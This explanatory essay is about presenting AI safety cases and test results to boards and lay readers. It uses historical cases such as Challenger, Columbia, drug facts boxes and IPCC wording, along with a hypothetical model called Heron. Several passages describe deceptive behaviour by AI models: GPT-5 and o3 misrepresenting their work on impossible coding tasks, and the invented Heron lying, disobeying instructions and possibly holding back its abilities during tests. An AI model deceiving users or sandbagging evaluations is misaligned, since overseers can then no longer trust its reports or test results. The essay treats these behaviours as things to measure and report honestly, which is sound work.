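*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports a larger trial, with 256 people, that compared teams using BARD with individuals using Google's office software. The Melbourne team tested its own system, SWARM, with professional analysts. According to *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), groups using SWARM drafted reports together with a technique called "Contending Analyses", and their reports were better reasoned than those analysts produced with their organisations'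 normal methods.

| Trial | Used the tool | Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARD, individuals | 29 members of the public | 30 people with a word processor | 0.85 (Glass's delta) |
| BARD, teams | 25 teams | 58 individuals | 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the problem (Glass's delta) |
| SWARM | Groups of professional analysts | Analysts' normal methods | 1.37 (Cohen's *d*, a similar measure) |

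These are very large effects, but they do not all come from diagrams. The second BARD trial compared teams with individuals, so some of the improvement may be due to teamwork. About half of its participants also dropped out. SWARM also combined group work with a new technique. The first BARD trial is the clearest evidence for Bayesian networks, because everyone worked alone.

The test problems also suited BARD. One asked people to combine pieces of evidence that were not independent, as in Heron's two tests. But BARD's problems supplied the correct probabilities, so people mainly had to combine them properly. In AI safety, the probabilities themselves are disputed. Software could do Larkfield's arithmetic perfectly and still give a useless answer if the 10 per cent chance of holding back were wrong.

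All these trials measured how well people reasoned and wrote, not whether a minister or director who read the reports made a better decision. A director who looks at a finished network for ten minutes doesn't get the practice that the participants got from building one.

Argument maps, which show claims and reasons without probabilities, have had smaller effects. *Individuals vs. BARD* cites a review in which a one-semester university course using argument maps raised critical-thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. Students are closer to a lay audience than safety engineers are, but board members will not have a semester of training before they vote on a release.

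### Recording doubts and removing them

If GSN encourages writers to look only for support, they could keep the diagram and change what they put in it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which engineers record every reason they can find to doubt a claim and then try to remove each one. There are three types of doubt:

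| Type | Meaning | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false. | A customer has already used Heron to break into a hospital network. |
| Undermining | The evidence is wrong. | The logs leave out attempts that crashed. |
| Undercutting | The evidence may be right, but it does not establish the claim. | Larkfield stopped each attempt after an hour. |

A non-expert could use the list as a set of questions. The third type is the easiest to miss, because Larkfield could truthfully confirm both that Heron failed and that its logs were accurate.

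BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other products where failures can be dangerous, has used the method on a real product, preparing six safety cases between 2010 and 2016, each in two versions. Hobbs, who worked there, explains that the company made a GSN version because outside auditors expected one, and a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. The auditors therefore got the version with no numbers and few ways to express doubt. All six cases satisfied them.

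For its 2018 case, the company used eliminative argumentation in a GSN diagram and found more than twenty problems that it had missed. It could fix some immediately, but others would take longer, so it sent the certification body thirteen requests to correct them over time.

One problem involved an automatic check on new code. In earlier years, the company had asked programmers whether they followed the process, and they said yes. When it asked whether they could think of a time when someone had not followed it, some mentioned that programmers did not always publish new results after changing and resubmitting their code. They had been uneasy about this for some time but hadn't thought it serious enough to report. The company learned from similar questions that it did not always send customers its bug list on schedule, and that one type of test did not fully represent the random errors that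 occur in real use.

This was one company's experience, not a controlled experiment. A seventh review of the same product might have found some of these problems with any new method, and Hobbs acknowledges that an ordinary audit could have found the ones he describes. But fresh attention alone is unlikely to explain more than twenty discoveries after six successful certifications. The wording of the questions probably explains many of them. A director could ask Larkfield's engineers the same kind of question without a diagram, such as "Can you think of a test that did not go as the report describes?"

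Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, likewise argues that engineers need a better process more than new notations. In his method, developers look for challenges to each level of the argument before drawing the next. GSN has also changed since the version that Hobbs criticised. The 2021 standard lets writers add challenges to a diagram but does not require them to.

Hawkins also wants to separate the argument that a system's risks are under control from the reasons to trust that argument, because mixing them makes a safety case long and hard to follow. This would make Larkfield's main diagram shorter. But for Heron, the biggest doubt is whether the tests can be trusted, and Larkfield would need to put that doubt on the same page as the main argument so that a director who read only that page wouldn't miss it.

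### Confidence numbers

Many directors would still like a single number for how confident they should be. Hobbs and colleagues show how to calculate one for two independent pieces of evidence that an algorithm is correct. Engineers are 90 per cent confident in their test results, but think the tests alone give only 17 per cent support to the claim. They are 50 per cent confident in an unchecked mathematical proof, which would fully support the claim if it were right. With no other reason to believe the claim:

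confidence = 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 58 per cent

Raising confidence in the test results to 100 per cent would add less than one percentage point to the total. If experts checked the proof and became 90 per cent confident in it, the total would rise to 92 per cent. The calculation can help people decide what to check next, even if nobody believes the 58 per cent figure. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using the numbers this way, as starting points to vary. They warn that software can combine several rough estimates, such as "about 80 per cent", into a result as precise as 73.3662625 per cent.

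In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence. Most of the proposers had supported their method with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked instead for examples that gave implausible ones, staying close to the originals so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found such examples for nine of the twelve proposals.

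A board that sees only the average confidence in a safety case's claims may not know that the case has almost certainly failed. Suppose the case needs ten independent claims to be true, and its writers are 95 per cent confident in nine of them and 5 per cent confident in the tenth. The average is 86 per cent, which sounds fairly safe, but the chance that all ten are true is about 3 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway point out that an imperfect method could still do better on average than the alternatives, so one bad answer doesn't prove that a method is worse than human judgment, which also fails. But a method's supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that it does better, and Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods gave trustworthy results in practice. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on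 them to approve a critical system.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried putting numbers on part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated the total in two ways, by multiplying the confidence in each component and by adding up the doubts. Either way, 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent in each component:

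0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95, and 7 × 0.7 per cent ≈ 5 per cent of doubt

If an argument had fifty components, each held with 99.3 per cent confidence, multiplying these figures would give only about 70 per cent confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach 99.3 per cent for claims that depend on judgments about the future. They suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help, since the claim could then survive if one of them failed.

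They propose getting the individual numbers through a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own. Language models would play all the experts. This would make the process easier to repeat and inspect, but similar models could make the same mistake every time. The researchers also want people from outside the company to search for defeaters, which seems to protect better against such mistakes.

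For executives with limited technical backgrounds, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually rather than in text wherever possible. The BARD and SWARM trials don't support or contradict this advice, because they didn't test how executives read such displays.

Any picture would have to separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who may predict a 70 per cent chance of sunshine and be 95 per cent confident in that prediction. Larkfield might likewise claim that the chance of a serious attack is below 1 per cent a year, and be 95 per cent confident in its argument. A director who sees a dial at 95 per cent could easily think that the chance of an attack is 5 per cent. In fact, the 5 per cent is the chance that the argument fails to support the claim, and the dial would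 not show how large the risk might be in that case.

Larkfield could instead give both figures from its Bayesian network, 2.7 and 11 per cent, with the assumption behind each. A director who saw them would know to ask why Larkfield had put the chance of holding back at 10 per cent.

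## The charts shown before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

Test results usually reach decision makers as charts and slides, so someone has already chosen which results to include and how to show them. NASA's managers relied on such material before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, each of which destroyed a space shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Critics have blamed the charts in both cases, but it is less certain that better charts would have saved anyone.

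### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, when forecasters expected 26 to 29°F, a few degrees below freezing. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Its engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint in time when the rocket fired. Hot gas could then get past the first ring, a problem they called blow-by. If it also got past the second, it could destroy the shuttle.

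The evening before the launch, the engineers faxed 13 charts to NASA and presented their case by telephone conference. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later explained the problem to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident by comparing a cold ring to a brick being pushed into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. During the call, the engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. After that flight, they had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that a lot of hot gas had got past the first ring.

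Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much less gas had got past on that flight, but he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and returned to recommend a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

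Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, told the commission that his company normally had to show that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that this one would fail, and could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

### The flights without damage

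The shuttle had flown 24 times before, and heat or gas had affected the O-rings on seven of those flights. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers looked at temperature only among the flights with damage. Those flights were spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The picture changes when the other flights are included:

| Ring temperature | Flights with damage | All flights | Share with damage |
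|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100 per cent |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 20 | 15 per cent |

Four of the seven flights with damage were cold and three were warm, so a chart of only those flights shows little difference. A chart of all 24 flights shows damage on all four cold flights but on only three of the 20 warm ones (15 per cent). If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300 (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). The commission chose where to divide cold flights from warm ones after seeing the results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, but it is still strong.

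AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose Larkfield runs 3,000 tasks that take less than an hour and 60 longer ones, and Heron disobeys its instructions in six of each. That is 0.2 per cent of the short tasks and 10 per cent of the long ones. If Larkfield showed only the 12 cases of disobedience, task length would seem not to matter.

It is unclear whether anyone at the conference saw a plot of the flights with damage. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in 1989 that such a plot was important in the discussion. Cherry reprints their plot in *Challenger*. It is roughly U-shaped because the flights at 53 and 75°F both had more than one damaged ring. Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the true trend if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two. But the engineers' charts gave ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, so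 the managers may have had even less data than this plot shows.

Dalal and his colleagues used all the flights for which they had data, 23 in total, to estimate how temperature affected the rings. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

Here p is the probability of damage, and the statisticians chose a and b to fit the past flights as closely as possible. If b is negative, each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by the same factor. The statisticians combined the probability of damage with estimates of how likely a damaged joint was to fail completely. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature at which NASA launched Challenger, and at least 2 per cent at 60°F.

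A manager could have used the two risk estimates, one for 31°F and one for a warmer day, more easily than any plot. Waiting for a warmer day would have made the flight much safer, but a 2 per cent risk still means losing about one shuttle in every 50 launches. The estimate for 31°F is less certain, because no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F and the statisticians had to extend their curve by 22 degrees. A good chart would mark where the data end. The engineers only wanted NASA to stay within the temperature range it had already tried, so their recommendation didn't depend on any curve.

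### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, an expert on chart design, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but displayed their evidence badly. Six of the 13 charts contained no data on ring temperatures or damage, and six others covered one without relating it to the other. Tufte drew a single chart that showed every flight in order of temperature and scored the damage to its rings. The 53°F flight scored 11 and the 75°F flight scored 4. He wrote that with such a chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

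*Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) argues that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. They had ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and received none of it. Tufte's damage score also combined erosion, heating and blow-by. The engineers mainly feared blow-by, because it meant a ring had not sealed. Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, which could differ a lot. On the flight with rings at 53°F, the air was at 64°F.

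Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his point about missing data is strong, and it clears the engineers of the charge that they had the evidence and failed to show it. His complaint about temperatures matters less to the general lesson, because Dalal and his colleagues plotted calculated joint temperatures and found the same trend. The commission concluded that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. They needed to do that analysis months before the telephone call, rather than in the few hours leading up to it.

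Tufte's claim about the launch itself is speculation. Managers who demanded proof of failure might have responded to even a perfect chart by pointing to the three warm flights with damage, or to the ground tests below 53°F in which the rings had held. But Hardy and another senior NASA official testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were against it, which they could have been told without a chart.

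NASA had also lost an earlier warning about temperature when an analysis was shortened. In February 1985, the 18-page version prepared for one of its reviews stated that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. By the most senior review, the analysis had been cut to a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

Even an accurate comparison with a danger limit can mislead. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst loss so far in that kind of joint was 0.053 inches, less than half that limit. But earlier reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches with a limit of 0.095, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. Both comparisons used real figures, but bar charts of the two would have given a manager very different impressions.

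### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off during Columbia's launch and hit its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers studied whether the foam could have caused serious damage and presented their findings to NASA in slides.

One slide dealt with the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. According to its title, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the engineers' method tended to overestimate damage. Below the title were several levels of bullet points in progressively smaller type. Near the bottom, the engineers noted that the real impact was well outside the range of their tests. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. A manager had to read to that line and divide the two figures to learn that the foam was 640 times as large as anything the engineers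 had tested.

Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February. *PowerPoint*, an article on information visualisation, reprints a passage in which the official accident board wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it was about a threat to life. Explanations and supporting details had been lost as information moved up the organisation. NASA had repeatedly given the board slides when it expected technical reports, and the board criticised "the endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". A second review group reached a similar conclusion in 2005, according to The Cynefin Co.

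A case study from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that people passed slides on to colleagues who had not attended the briefing, and that the word "significant" on this slide was ambiguous. An engineer may call damage significant because it is measurable, while a manager may take the word to mean dangerous. Larkfield could cause the same confusion by writing that Heron gave attackers "no significant help". A statistician would take this to mean that a small test had failed to detect a difference, but a director might think the difference was too small to matter.

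The slide was probably not the main cause of the disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described an organisation that had tolerated foam strikes for years without enough engineering justification. The slide was about tiles, while the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. NASA had also dropped the temperature warning in 1985, two years before PowerPoint went on sale, so the problem could occur without the software.

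A full report also doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened with the Nimrod. The Columbia board wanted more detail and Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, but a first page stating the most important limit in plain words would have helped in both cases. For Columbia, it could have said "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested." For Heron, it could say "We stopped every attack after one hour."

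### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

Two well-known experiments suggested that any chart makes an argument more convincing than it deserves, which might worry a safety team, but other researchers could not reproduce the results.

David McCabe and Alan Castel (2008) gave students short articles about brain research, some with conclusions that the evidence did not support, such as that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. Students thought the reasoning made more sense when the article came with a picture of a brain than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

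Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tried to build on this finding and failed. They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, combined their results with the original data, and concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink gave about 60 people a text saying that a drug reduced colds. Some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated the information in the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97 per cent believed that the drug worked, compared with 68 per cent of those who read only the text. Tal and Wansink suggested that the chart made the claim look scientific. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data.

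Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) repeated the study four times with people recruited online. Adding the chart did not make the text more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. The chart may have helped people understand how well the drug worked, but probably only very slightly. These replications are larger and more careful than the original, so a developer has little reason to avoid charts for fear that they will unduly persuade a board. But the participants were judging simple claims about health, and nobody has shown that directors react the same way to a safety case.

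The content of a picture seems to matter more than its mere presence. An icon array is a grid of small figures, one for each patient or test, with the affected ones in a different colour. Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer (2009) found that adding icon arrays to medical statistics helped students and older adults, including those who were poor with numbers, understand how much a treatment reduced a risk.

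Icon arrays probably help because they show the whole group. In a later study, the same researchers found that people paid too much attention to how many patients had died and too little to the total number of patients. Suppose an older model failed 10 tests out of 100 and Heron failed 20 out of 800. Heron has more failures but a much lower failure rate, 2.5 per cent compared with 10 per cent. In the study's medical examples, icon arrays made people notice differences in group size and judge the risks more accurately.

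Icon arrays may also reduce the influence of a vivid story. Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel (2005) asked people to choose between two heart treatments after reading statistics and individual patients' accounts. The accounts had less influence when the statistics came with an icon array. Icon arrays could therefore help a board that has just heard a frightening account of what a criminal might do with Heron.

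Icon arrays, like the counts of people in a court case, work best when the numbers are real and not too small. Larkfield would need a million icons to show a risk of one in a million.

### Charts of AI test results

OpenAI made two mistakes in its charts when it launched its model GPT-5 in a video on 7 August 2025. One chart compared scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent, the earlier model o3 69.1 and GPT-4o 30.8. OpenAI drew the bars for o3 and GPT-4o at the same height, so GPT-5 seemed far ahead of both. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) reports that a bar for 52.8 per cent was also taller than the one for 69.1.

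The other chart showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. Its labels gave 50.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 47.4 per cent for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. The GPT-5 label was wrong and should have read 16.5 per cent, though many viewers assumed that the error was in the bars. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published the same day, gives rates of 0.17 and 0.47, which match the bars.

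The labels were wrong for deception and the bars were wrong for coding, so a viewer who trusted only one of them would have misread one of the results. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed tired staff who had been working late. That is plausible, since the wrong label made GPT-5 look worse. But anyone could have caught both errors by measuring the bars, and a company that draws a safety chart should have someone check it against the original data.

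Even a corrected chart leaves out much of what a lay reader needs. The system card explains that the coding tasks were impossible to complete, for example because the model had no network access, and that a response counted as deceptive if the model misrepresented what it had done. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks of this kind and rewarded it for admitting failure, so its lower deception rate may not mean that it is more honest in general. Outside researchers designed a test of whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. The improvement on that test was much smaller, with GPT-5 declining 53 per cent of the time and o3 44 per cent.

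The measured rate of deception can depend more on how deception is defined than on which model is tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an outside evaluation in which the evaluators later adopted a stricter definition for one impossible coding task. The measured rate for the same model fell from 57 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

Readers also need to know how many tasks there were. For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, an approximate 95 per cent margin of error is:

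margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A rate of 16.5 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 200 tasks and about 2 points with 1,000. Either would leave GPT-5 well ahead of o3. The margin matters more when scores are close. On SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5 per cent, 0.4 points below GPT-5, whose score had a margin of about 4 points.

Omitted tasks could also have changed that ranking. OpenAI disclosed on its corrected chart that it had used 477 of the test's 500 tasks. GPT-5 would have scored 71.5 per cent if it had failed the other 23, and 76.1 per cent if it had solved them all. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the omission, because when it released an earlier model that April, it explained that it could not run 23 of the tasks on its own systems. It also gave the score that model would have received if those tasks were counted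 as failures, which makes the omission much easier for a reader to judge.

Companies also choose which version of a result to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that September. The model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2 within about a day. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few points and that it had been correcting its figures to give the best estimates. Some of the changes favoured its rivals. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders could not tell whether a 2-point change was larger than chance would explain.

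OpenAI's announcement also stated that its scores were the highest at any effort level. Reporting the best of several results raises a score even if the model hasn't improved. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the average. Whether this is misleading depends on what the test measures. For a dangerous ability, such as hacking, it is cautious to report the highest score, because an attacker will also look for the best settings. For tests of honesty or refusals, it is cautious to report the worst score.

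Larkfield could put most of this information beside a single bar. Suppose it tests how often Heron lies about impossible tasks, and Heron does so in 33 of 200:

| What a reader needs | What Larkfield could write |
|---|---|
| Denominator | Heron lied in 33 of 200 tasks, or 16.5 per cent. |
| Omitted runs | Another 23 tasks crashed. If Heron had lied in all of them, the rate would be 25 per cent. |
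| Uncertainty | With 200 independent tasks, the 95 per cent range is about 11 to 22 per cent. |
| Danger threshold | Before the test, we decided not to sell a model that lied in more than 10 per cent of tasks. |

Developers are most likely to leave out the threshold, partly because there is no agreement on what rate of deception would be dangerous. They usually compare a new model with an older one. If Larkfield's previous model had lied in 47 per cent of tasks, a chart of the two would show a large improvement. If the chart also had a line at 10 per cent, a director could see at once that Heron had failed.

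## Drug facts boxes and climate likelihood words

A developer that designs its own chart can leave out whatever looks bad. A standard format makes this harder, because everyone has to fill in the same table or use the same words. Medicine and climate science each have a format that researchers have tested on the public. The drug facts box is a short table of a medicine's benefits and harms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches fixed probabilities to words such as "likely".

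### The drug facts box

American drug companies advertise prescription medicines directly to the public. Steven Woloshin, a doctor at Dartmouth Medical School, complained to HealthDay News in 2009 that an advert may claim a drug reduces the risk of stroke by 30 per cent without telling readers "30 percent of what". He and his colleagues Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch designed a box to answer that question. They modelled it on the nutrition label on packaged food. According to *Better, and ‘healthier’ decision making through information technology*, a report from a 2011 conference, it covers what the drug is for, who should and should not take it, and what the clinical trials showed. For an invented heart drug, it might look like this:

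| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | – | Preventing a first heart attack |
| Who should not take it | – | People with liver disease |
| Had a heart attack within five years | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Had muscle pain | 5 in 100 | 6 in 100 |

An advertiser could truthfully claim that this drug cuts heart attacks by a third. The box shows that for every 100 people who take the drug for five years, it prevents one heart attack and causes about one case of muscle pain.

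Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the drug facts box in 2009. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post. Everyone saw adverts for two drugs with invented names and real trial data. Some people got facts boxes with the adverts, and the others got the usual summary of risks and side effects.

The first trial asked 231 participants to choose between two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly more effective. Of those who saw the boxes, 68 per cent chose the better drug, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The groups were fairly small (109 and 122 people), but the margin of error on that 37-point gap is only about 12 points. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70 per cent of those who saw the boxes recognised that the better drug was "a lot more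 effective", compared with 8 per cent of those who didn't.

The second trial had 219 participants and used two drugs for heart disease. Among participants who saw the box, 72 per cent correctly stated how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those who did not, 9 per cent did so, and 65 per cent overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are very large, but the table itself may explain little of them. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that studies of fact boxes have often compared them with material that lacked the same information. People who never saw the size of a benefit were unlikely to state it correctly, so a paragraph with the same numbers might have worked almost as well. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* describes a guideline on health information that could include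 only two small trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation.

The 2009 trials also tested whether people could see which drug worked better, not whether they could tell good evidence from bad. Schwartz and Woloshin came closer to testing that in a 2011 national trial, which Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises. Of the people who got a brief explanation that the safety of new drugs is uncertain, 53 per cent chose the older of two heartburn drugs, compared with 34 per cent of those who got no explanation. Adding advice on what to do made no difference. A sentence about the state of the evidence can therefore be enough to change a lay reader's decision.

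### Why American regulators did not require the box

In 2009 an advisory committee unanimously recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopt the drug facts box. The following year Congress told the agency to find out whether standard summaries with numbers would improve decisions about medicines and, if so, to write rules. The agency decided not to write rules and explained why in *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*.

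Eight FDA medical officers had already tried to make drug facts boxes for real drugs. They liked the idea but struggled with drugs that treat several conditions or whose trials measured different things in different patients. One of the agency's advisers asked, "How do we decide what gets in the box and what doesn't get in". Using only the largest or latest trial could mislead readers. The FDA concluded that no single format would suit every drug.

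Its own research mostly supported giving people numbers. In one experiment, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw an advert for an invented drug and then answered questions about it from memory. Among those who saw a printed advert, 42 per cent of people given the benefit as both a count and a percentage reported it correctly, compared with 3 per cent of people given no numbers. Bar charts and tables helped more people remember it. People also liked the drug more when the numbers showed that it worked well than when they showed that it worked poorly, as a regulator would want.

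However, people generally thought that the more effective drug was also less risky, even though the two drugs' risks were identical. A director who has just watched Heron write excellent software could make the same mistake about its safety. A box for Heron should therefore keep benefits and harms in separate rows, and a board could discuss the harms first.

The FDA accepted that a standard summary might work for a drug with one use and straightforward trials. It could have started with those drugs, and it isn't clear why its rules had to cover every drug. Its objection to a standard summary is stronger for AI, because people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. A single box for Heron would leave out nearly all of them, so Larkfield would need a box for each important setting, each listing a few specific harms.

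The agency's decision left a gap that still exists. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, cite research showing that the labels of new cancer drugs reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. The reviewers now summarise such uncertainties in a table, but the documents containing it can run to hundreds of pages, and most of the table's content never reaches the label. Woloshin co-wrote the paper, so its support for clearer summaries is unsurprising, but the missing uncertainties are documented. Doctors who read only the label can easily overestimate the strength of the evidence, as could readers of the public version of an AI risk report.

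### What readers think "very unlikely" means

The IPCC uses words to express likelihood because its scientists often disagree about the exact probability. Its readers can look up what each word means, but most probably don't. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community understood the words. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the report's writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's definitions at any time, and others saw a range of numbers beside the word in every sentence.

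| IPCC's words | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
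| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Readers interpreted the extreme words as closer to 50 per cent than the official scale does. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent. When the sentence gave no range, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean about one chance in three, more than three times the official maximum and no lower than "unlikely". Access to the official scale helped only a little. Putting the range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official limits from 53 to 41 per cent.

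Some of the confusion about low probabilities may have come from the test itself. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the originals, and some of the results were double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. But AI risk reports contain similar sentences, such as Anthropic's claim that it is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment, which takes some work to understand.

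Budescu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where he worked, reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported in SciDev.Net in 2014 that, overall, 27 per cent of readers understood the words as the IPCC intended, compared with 40 per cent when the range appeared beside them. For the most extreme words, adding the range doubled the share of correct readings.

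A majority therefore still misread the statements, even with the answer printed in front of them. Budescu suspected that people could not fully set aside their own views about the climate. Directors who already think AI is safe, or dangerous, may likewise let their views affect how they read a developer's figures.

Two IPCC writers disagreed about how to respond to the study. One thought the panel should consider it carefully. The other saw no need to change the current wording, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the wording. People usually assume that others give a word the same meaning they do, so a reader who has misunderstood "very likely" has no reason to object.

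Readers also infer things from likelihood words that the writer did not intend. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, readers took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 20 per cent. But 48 per cent thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent for "a small possibility". In another, people thought forecasts of rising temperatures rested on weaker evidence when they were worded with "unlikely". "Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why something will not happen, so it may be a bad word for warning a board about a rare catastrophe. A range of 10 to 33 per cent, like "a small probability", drew attention to the possibility that the outcome would happen.

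Forensic scientists have a similar scale for likelihood ratios. In Britain, the recommended phrase for a ratio between 1 and 10 is "weak or limited" support, and higher ratios have phrases such as "moderate" and "strong". The lowest phrase can shift jurors' beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence, as it did in experiments by Martire and her colleagues. Climate readers who misjudge "very likely" usually still shift their beliefs in the right direction.

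A likelihood word may be unnecessary alongside a number. When researchers tested NATO's scale for intelligence reports, people understood a numerical range alone about as well as a range with a word.

### Rewriting a sentence about AI risk

Anthropic's first risk report called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A reader cannot tell from that phrase what might happen, over what period, or whether "very low" means one chance in 50 or one in a million. Larkfield could write the following about Heron, with figures invented for the example:

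> We estimate a chance of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 that Heron, used through our chat service in 2027, enables an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a day or more. This is the range of six experts' judgments, not a measured rate.

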